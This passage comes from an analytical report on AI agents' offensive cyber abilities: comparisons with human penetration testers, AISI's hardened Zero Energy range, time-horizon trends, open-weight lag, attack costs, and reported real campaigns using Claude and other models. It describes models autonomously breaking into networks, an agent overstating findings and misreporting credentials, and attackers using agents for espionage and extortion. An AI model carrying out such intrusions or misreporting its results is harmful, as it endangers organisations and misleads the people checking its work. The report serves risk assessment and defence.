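| Researchers' agent, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
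| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The version that combined several companies' models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank does not depend much on how the researchers weighted the scores, since it came second for harm and third for difficulty. It might have come first in a stricter contest, because the winning professional had researched the network extensively before receiving the computer supplied for the test.

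The abstract reports that the agent came second and that it cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but these results belong to different versions of the agent. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and beat five of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per confirmed finding for the cheap version, $66 for the expensive one and $87 for the average professional, so by late 2025 agents could save money on this work. These figures leave out the benefits and overheads of employing people, as well as the cost of supervising the agent, which someone watched at all times.

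The agent's main advantage was following several leads at once, with up to eight copies working in parallel. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas the agent would have sent a copy to investigate immediately. Both versions of the agent also found a flaw in an outdated server that no human found. The server's web page would not open in a modern browser, so the professionals gave up.

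But the agent often moved on too quickly. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, while the agent reported what it had found and started on something else. On one system it reported minor configuration errors and missed a flaw that would have given it control of the machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw, which required using a graphical interface. The agent also made more false reports than the professionals, and sometimes mistook a failed login for a successful one because the server returned a normal-looking response.

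To find out why the agent missed flaws, Lin and colleagues gave its GPT-5 version hints about four that people had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint. They conclude that its difficulty lay in recognising promising places to look, rather than in carrying out the attack once it knew what to do. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered four flaws with a single attempt at each level of hint. The results were also erratic. For one flaw, the agent succeeded when told only which machine to look at, but failed with the most detailed hints.

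The professionals also found much more as a group than any one tester did. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people noticed. In the 2026 trial by Yu and colleagues, however, almost all the testers who reached internal systems with an agent's help got in the same way. An organisation that replaced several testers with one agent might therefore find a narrower range of vulnerabilities, even if the agent outscored most of the people it replaced.

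A live network is more realistic than a simulation, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people and one run of each version are too few for statistical tests. The scoring also rewarded a list of separate flaws, so an agent could do well without getting deep into the network. Yu and colleagues' agent later showed the same weakness when it worked alone.

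### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. The company's office, management and research systems are separate, and its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, automated security software on individual machines, and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

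*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether models could find and exploit a path through a network whose design had been through threat modelling (a systematic review of how someone might attack it) and a security review. The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. It gave the agents a machine connected to the network, but no login credentials or internet access. Their objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

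| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time to solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost to solve | $168 | $429 | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's equipment. The figures for time and cost come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which also reports that a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. That is less than the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones, so a larger token budget can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder range more reliably than Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones.

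The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but this does not prove that it would always succeed. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would do the same about one time in twenty. Even that rate would be well above the 6 in 10 that the best model had achieved on The Last Ones.

Both Astra models cost $10 to $11 per hour in a typical run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That time is the basis for the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Some coverage said the model had done in five hours what took people five months. As Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), this compares the time taken to break into the network with the time taken to build it. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the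 same range.

Success on small tasks can be a poor predictor of success on a whole attack. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94 per cent on single tasks that simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra had 100 per cent. Yet Astra solved the Zero Energy range on every attempt, while Sol never did. Part of the reason is that the small tasks had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. AISI notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

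AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. After the results, the NCSC urged organisations to review their defences.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the models do with those safeguards on. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI then released the model with tighter limits on high-risk security work, and vets people who want broader access. A member of the public who asked the released version to attack a company should therefore get a very different result.

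The configuration error mainly affected the start of the attack, because it let the models reach internal systems that should have been accessible only after they broke into an outer machine. The models still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could break into such a company from outside.

The result is still good evidence of what the models could do once inside the network. In The Last Ones, the agent also started inside the network, so the error does not invalidate the comparison between the two ranges. Real attackers often start from a similar position after buying a stolen password or tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much the error helped.

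Some of the network's technical defences were weaker than they would be in a well-run company. AISI turned off one group of built-in Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. Those fixes might have blocked some of what the models did, although many companies take longer than two months to install them.

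The absence of a security team is probably the most serious limitation. Automated software was running on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. The median successful run lasted 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly two days with GPT-6 Astra, so a security team would have had a long time to notice. If, for illustration, a team had a 5 per cent chance of spotting the intruder each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would get through its median run undetected about 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra about 11 per cent. Speed could matter much more against an active defender than the saving of $261 suggests, unless the faster model also sets off more alerts per hour. We cannot tell from AISI's test whether it would. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about half the time on Irregular's small evasion tasks, which suggests that detection would be a real obstacle.

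Other features of the range could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real network. It was small and had no cloud services, no real users to deceive with a fake email, and none of the forgotten old systems with ten-year-old flaws that accumulate in most organisations. Thesis9 observes that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models also had a narrower goal than a spy would, because they did not need to find and remove valuable data or keep their access for months.

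AISI regards the result as a minimum. A better scaffold, a larger budget or an expert steering the agent could all improve performance, and the trial by Yu and colleagues suggests that steering in particular could help. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. However, its claim applies to performance on this range, and the models could do much worse on defended networks. So far AISI has run only OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy range.

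### Research in the middle of an operation

It made sense to count success on the earlier ranges mainly as automation of operations, because AISI had planted the weaknesses and the agent had to find them, apply suitable techniques and put the steps in the right order. On Zero Energy, AISI knew of no sequence of steps that would reach the goal. The models formed hypotheses about how the defended systems worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI described this as original research and had not seen it on its ranges before.

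This task involved both automating an operation and writing exploits. The models had to cross a network and reach an objective, and they had to invent some of the steps because known ones were not enough. The median cost of $168 covers both kinds of work, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

The combination could matter more to an attacker than either ability alone. An agent that can develop a missing technique during the attack removes one of the obstacles that stop novices, even if its operator does not understand what was missing. This is an inference rather than a measured uplift, because AISI did not have novices run the models.

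Working out a new technique can also make later attacks cheaper. In an invented example, $120 of the $168 goes on working out the technique and $48 on routine steps. If the technique works on ten similar networks, attacking all ten costs $600 ($60 each) instead of $1,680. The saving depends on how much the networks have in common. A technique that exploits a standard product might work in thousands of companies, while one that relies on a company's unusual configuration might never work again.

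The result challenges one of Heelan's reasons for expecting agents to master exploit writing before operations on live networks, but leaves another untested. Zero Energy shows that agents can do research on the network they are attacking, without a private copy to practise on. But nobody was there to respond when an experiment failed, so the models could keep going after mistakes that might have ended a real intrusion.

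A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results evidence of the second ability. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what counts as hardened, since AISI had turned some protections off, and Irregular saw no success by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets.

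Ordinary maintenance also protects a network less completely against agents that can do research of this kind. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but the models still got through, helped by missing fixes and the configuration error. AISI could measure the two abilities separately by giving the models the finished techniques at the start of some runs and comparing the length of those runs with that of runs where the models had to develop their own.

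## How fast measured performance is rising

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the security tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from that spring, were well above this trend, but AISI could not tell how far above because they reliably solved even its longest tasks.

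### From test scores to a time horizon

A rise from 40 to 60 per cent on an easy test may mean less than a rise from 0 to 5 per cent on a hard one. METR, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress in software engineering, deals with this by describing each task by the time a skilled person would need for it. Security researchers have borrowed the method, which has four steps:

1. Researchers give each task a length in expert time. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
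2. They have a model attempt the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve of success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.
4. They repeat this for the best models of each period, plot the horizons by release date, and fit an exponential curve to get the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is normally a logistic one. If h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

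1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls off. With b = 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours then has an 80 per cent horizon of only 30 minutes, because 80 per cent means odds of four to one, and reaching those odds takes two halvings of the task's length. With b = 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon would be seven and a half minutes. Horizons are therefore comparable only at the same success rate.

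A horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. After two years, the slower horizon is 8 times its starting length and the faster one is about 34 times.

AISI expects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's own suite. The 16 minutes measure the task's difficulty, not the model's working time. The model also could not reliably complete a two-hour job split into eight pieces of that length. If its chances on each piece were independent, it would get all eight right only about 17 per cent of the time.

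### AISI's two estimates

AISI calculates horizons from what it calls its narrow suite, a set of self-contained tasks such as attacking websites or working out what a program does without its source code. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the earlier estimate, from November 2025. At a 50 per cent success rate, the best models' horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so progress may have been faster.

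The two estimates cover different periods. The February estimate of 4.7 months covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The November estimate also includes the slower period before that. The difference between them therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models started improving faster in the three months between the estimates. AISI calls the change an acceleration, which seems right if it means that models have improved faster since late 2024 than they did before.

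A trend fitted to a few models can depend heavily on one of them, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) refitted its trend leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. Completion rates, which don't depend on a fitted curve, also rose. Models completed just over 10 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level security tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

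AISI's suite had too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reliably. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. At the February trend, horizons should grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before Mythos Preview, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, while Mythos Preview was solving tasks 30 to 45 times that long. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at security work, but the jump was still far larger than the trend would predict.

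To place the curve in step 3, researchers need failures as well as successes. If a model succeeds at every task, any horizon beyond the longest task fits the results. Six tasks can't even establish an eight-hour horizon with much confidence, since a model that solves 61 per cent of eight-hour tasks would solve all six in a random sample about one time in twenty. AISI also had few human timings for these six tasks. It could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

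### Estimates by other researchers

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gave an early estimate by applying METR's method to five security benchmarks. It found a doubling time of about five months and a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. AISI's figure for the same period was over an hour, so the choice of tasks and timings affects the length of a horizon much more than its growth rate.

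Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) sets out the weaknesses of that first study. Each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. Some of the times came from the first team to solve a competition task, who would be faster than a typical expert. Peters thought this could be an important reason the security horizons were so much shorter than METR's software horizons.

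Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, followed this with a larger study in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. The best models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50 per cent horizons of a little over three hours when given two million tokens per task. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, notes that both models were above even the faster trend line.

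METR's software series shows a similar pattern. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons double every 196.5 days over the whole period and every 130.8 days for models released since 2023.

| Series | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
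| Peters | Over about five years | 50% | About 5 | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, all models | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, recent models | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| METR (software), all models | Whole series | 50% | 6.5 | 3.6 times |
| METR (software), recent models | From 2023 | 50% | 4.3 | 6.9 times |

Estimates of the doubling time for recent models are fairly close, between 4.3 and 5.7 months. AISI's calculation from METR's data, using an 80 per cent success rate and models since late 2024, gives 4.2 months. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies share a method and many of the same models, so a flaw in the method could affect them all. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains that METR's update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is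 131 days with the new suite, about a fifth shorter than the 165 days with the old one.

METR was also running out of hard tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, and at the recent pace METR measured, time horizons would take about 15 months to grow that much. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the past few months.

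In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index of ability that doesn't use human completion times. Models' scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The evidence for a jump in the spring of 2026 therefore doesn't depend on AISI's six long tasks, although the index includes some of AISI's tests. Epoch AI could see a clear gap between the two models partly because harder benchmarks had just appeared, as both models were already close to the maximum score on several older ones.

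### Larger token budgets

Attackers can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps its results comparable over time, but attackers don't have to follow it.

For years, letting models use more tokens or turns made little difference, because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with the models of November 2025. AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models on their private tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. Both condensed the record of earlier work so that long runs would fit within the amount of text a model can process at once. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8 per cent of AISI's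 tasks were solved only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

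Whether a longer attempt is worth paying for depends on the target. If every attempt used its whole budget, an attacker with 50 million tokens could make one long attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success or 25 short ones with a 5 per cent chance each. Against 25 different targets, the short attempts would produce 1.25 break-ins on average, compared with 0.3 for the long one. An attacker who will take any victim should therefore prefer short attempts, but one who wants a particular company may need the long one, because repeating a short attempt won't help with a step the model only solves late. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on hard tasks first falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

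Lyptus found a much larger effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from two million tokens to ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, better models would have taken about ten months to produce the same gain. But the larger budget probably explains only part of it. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, and it would have solved some of those on a second try with the old budget. For example, a model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each task would solve about half of them the first time and three quarters after retrying its failures. The summary also lists no tasks longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation.

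Larger token budgets still make published doubling times harder to interpret. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed cap on tokens holds them back more than it does earlier models, and a trend measured under that cap will tend to understate progress. AISI warns that the finding about extra tokens may not apply to other fields, since METR's results suggest that large budgets help less with some software tasks. Security tasks may suit long runs because an agent can often check its own work, as Heelan argued about exploits.

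### How far open-weight models trail

People can run open-weight models outside their developers' control, so the time these models take to catch up with closed ones is the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 of AISI's narrow tasks. On a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was released five months after Opus 4.5 and matched it on the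 narrow tasks. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2.

Open models were fewer months behind the best closed models in 2026 than in 2025, but by a rough calculation the gap in ability was at least as wide. In 2025, with a lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of eight months, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. In 2026, with a lag of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

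Rival closed developers can catch up even faster than open-weight ones. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones only weeks after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Defenders whose plans rely on one company restricting its model could therefore have much less time than the lag of open-weight models suggests.

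In July, AISI said it could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. By December, it had found that an open-weight model performed comparably to the model that represented the closed frontier in June, at least in attacks on networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares Moonshot AI's model, released in October, with Anthropic's on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones.

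*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports both models' results on three cyber ranges. On the first, a small company network with basic protections, Kimi completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. The second range started the models outside the network, with a vulnerable website as the way in. Kimi completed it once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. In 12 attempts each, neither model solved Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's Astra models had beaten. With so few attempts, one model could be considerably better than the other without the results showing it. But it is clear that both can sometimes break into a modestly protected network and cannot yet get through a well-designed one.

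Kimi arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the range AISI had estimated in July. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better at security work than Mythos Preview, which had appeared in April, so open models may have needed more than six months to reach roughly that level. Moonshot also did not publish Kimi's parameters until November. AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the abilities of the best closed models of late 2026.

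The test also casts some doubt on how well a developer can restrain an open model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). AISI ran the model as Moonshot supplied it, and the model refused none of the tasks. AISI did not test exploit writing, so the reduction may have had more effect there.

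Few people could run this model at home. AsiaOne describes it as having around three trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take about three terabytes of memory. An attacker would need expensive hardware or a rented service, whose provider could in principle monitor its customers.

### What an attempt costs

The price of a long attempt with a frontier model barely changed between late 2025 and early 2026. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The cost of a given level of ability fell much faster, because cheaper open models reached it. AISI estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

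A price per token can mislead if a weaker model needs more tokens, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much, only five months after the closed model could first do the same work. These comparisons somewhat favour the open models because they exclude every task that either model sometimes failed, where a weaker model would waste the most attempts. They also use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models elsewhere.

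Faisal reports that a successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, but most runs failed. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, each success on the first range cost about $140, and the single success on the second cost about $420. The true figures are probably higher, because a failing agent may keep going until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. Even $420 is little compared with what a criminal might extort from a company, though it is a lot for an attacker who tries thousands of companies at random.

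Single tasks cost less. In AISI's study with Irregular, AISI's runs had a limit of 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. These prices would deter few attackers from trying a task several times.

### Whether exploit writing and operations are advancing at different rates

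In early 2026, models seemed to be better at writing exploits than at automating full operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model did well on single problems in vulnerability research and exploitation but could not carry out a full operation. It could not reliably put individual techniques in order and adapt when something went wrong. Irregular found the same pattern with GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed none of the company's long scenarios.

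Scores rose within months. In results collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent of runs on the same set of scenarios, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Mythos 5 36.7 per cent. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores from different developers are comparable. Over roughly the same period, models went from rarely writing full exploits for hardened software to doing so often. Both abilities rose from near zero in the first half of 2026, so their growth rates can't be used to determine which rose faster.

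Comparisons with open-weight models give conflicting results. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on narrow tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, which would suggest that catching up is harder on operations. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on one lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

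Kimi K3's results suggest the opposite. It wrote no full exploits in July's assessment by UK AISI / CAISI, but it did better on The Last Ones, a cyber range. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 there on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged step 28.5 and finished six or seven times. Counting only full successes may overstate how far Kimi K3 trails on exploits. With credit for partial progress, it scored about 42 per cent as much as the leading models on exploits and 60 per cent as much on the range. That still suggests a wider gap in exploit writing, but the evidence comes from one model on one test of each kind.

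The time-horizon series can't settle the question, because each series combines several skills in a single number. In Lyptus's study, the mix of skills also changes with task length. The shortest tasks, which last from seconds to a few minutes, mostly require the right terminal command. Tasks of several hours come from capture-the-flag competitions and from benchmarks that use real vulnerabilities, one of which only requires the model to make a program crash. A smooth line from 2019 to 2026 therefore connects early horizons, which mostly reflect whether models could write commands, with recent ones, which mostly reflect whether they could find or exploit flaws.

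Measuring separate doubling times for exploit writing and operations would require a set of tasks for each, with experts timed on both sets and the same models attempting both under the same token limits. The operations tasks would also need defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues recommended after their retest. The NCSC observes in *Sovereign by necessity?* that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so including defenders could change the results a great deal.

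Active defenders could affect how fast performance rises as well as how high it is. Longer attacks give defenders more time to notice the intruder. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling on undefended tests while success against defended networks rises much more slowly, unless new models also work faster or more stealthily.

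## What investigators have seen attackers do

By November 2026, investigators had described several campaigns in which AI agents broke into real organisations with little human direction. The agents mostly relied on weak passwords, exposed credentials and flaws that already had patches. There was much less evidence that attackers were using AI to exploit zero-days, although such attacks would be the hardest to detect.

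Case reports have no control group, so they cannot measure how much models help attackers. Their evidence depends on who investigated. An AI developer can read what its users asked for, but may not know whether a break-in succeeded. A company that responds to break-ins can examine the victim's machines, but usually has to infer from traces that a model was involved. A government agency learns a lot from the incidents that victims choose to report.

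### Espionage and extortion through Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic said that in September 2025 a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

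People chose the targets and built the scaffold. After that, by Anthropic's account, they stepped in at only four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a target to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If those were shares of human working time, automation could cut that time by at most a factor of five to ten (Amdahl's law). But the report gave no method for calculating the share. A model can send thousands of requests while a person makes six decisions, so counting actions would put the model's share near 100 per cent.

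The campaign was mainly an automated operation. The attackers relied on widely available security-testing software and did little advanced exploit development. The model wrote some code to exploit weaknesses it found, but Anthropic did not claim that the model had discovered a zero-day. The model also slowed the attackers by overstating its findings, reporting credentials that did not work, and presenting public information as secret, so someone had to check its results. Lin and colleagues' agents made similar false reports.

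Many security researchers were unconvinced. The most damaging criticism was that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Outsiders could not confirm who the attackers were or how much the model had done. The company also had to correct its announcement, which at first said the model made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

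Dan Goodin collected other objections for Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (November 2025). Some critics pointed to the low number of successes and compared the model to years-old hacking software. The comparison is fair for the techniques, but older software could not decide what to do with an unexpected result. The number of successes is also a poor measure of uplift, since a few break-ins at well-chosen targets may be very valuable to an intelligence service. Another critic doubted that attackers could get so much useful work from a model that often frustrated everyone else. RAND's retest and the trial by Yu and colleagues later weakened this objection by finding that coding agents could do most of the work of an intrusion. Those findings make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm its percentages.

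Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 had described a different use of the same coding agent. One criminal used it to attack at least 17 organisations, stealing data and threatening to publish it. The model went through victims' financial records to help decide how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. This is the kind of tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues predicted. Only the model's developer was well placed to discover it, because victims could not have told from the demand that a model had helped set the amount.

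OpenAI drew a more modest conclusion about its own users in an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models. It said attackers were adding AI to existing methods to work faster and had not gained new offensive abilities. Both companies could be right, since they were watching different people use different products.

### Weak passwords on hundreds of firewalls

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026) describes a case close to pure automation. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, or about 16 a day. Amazon thought the attacker was after money and was probably one person or a small group.

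The firewalls' owners had left the management pages reachable from the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the firewalls themselves. The 600 logins should be compared with what a person could do with a script, so they don't measure what AI added. AI probably mattered more in writing the attacker's software and planning what to do after each login. At several organisations, the attacker took over the system that manages staff accounts and targeted backups, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

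The evidence that AI was involved is unusually good, because the attacker left AI-written plans, working notes and source code on a publicly readable server. Amazon judged from this material that the attacker had low to medium skill, and that the same campaign would previously have required a larger and more capable team. The judgement about team size and ability has weaker support than the one about the attacker's skill, because it estimates what the campaign would have required without AI.

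The notes also show that the attacker mostly failed when trying anything beyond the simplest methods, because the targets had installed fixes, closed off the services the attacker needed, or ran versions that the flaw did not affect. The attacker then usually moved on to easier victims. In this case, AI helped someone of limited skill reach many targets, but did not get them into well-maintained systems. A more skilled operator might have done more with the same models.

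### A hundred companies for $5,000

By the autumn, an attacker could leave even more of the work to agents. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, describes a hacker who released a group of agents on 25 September and did nothing further. Over the next few weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Researchers estimated that the models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, cost about $5,000.

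Those figures come to about $4 per website and a success rate of 8 per cent, or $50 per company. That rate is far below the 69 per cent the best model achieved in the test on 300 servers, all of which had a flaw.

The campaign fits the expectation that automation on live networks would appear first in indiscriminate attacks, where attackers lose little if an attempt fails. It also marks a change since early 2026, when *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found almost no discussion among cybercriminals of using agents to expand most kinds of crime. One campaign does not show that the practice is common, but the price gives others a reason to copy it.

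The $50 figure leaves out the time the hacker spent on preparation, and a "breach" can mean anything from access to one account to control of a whole network. Forlini does not say what kinds of flaw the agents exploited or how much damage they did, so the case is much better evidence about scale than about exploit writing.

Some attackers don't pay for the models they use. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that criminals have been stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it, or running models through companies' hijacked cloud accounts. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. Even the long, expensive runs that AISI and Irregular tested would cost an attacker with a stolen account nothing, at least until the owner noticed the charges.

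In another October case, the founder of the AI coding platform OpenCode said that an autonomous model had been attacking the company's systems for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of users, Forlini reports, and some users lost as much as $1,700. The claim that AI was responsible came from the victim, and constant activity would not prove it, because an ordinary script can also run continuously.

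### The NCSC's findings of November 2026

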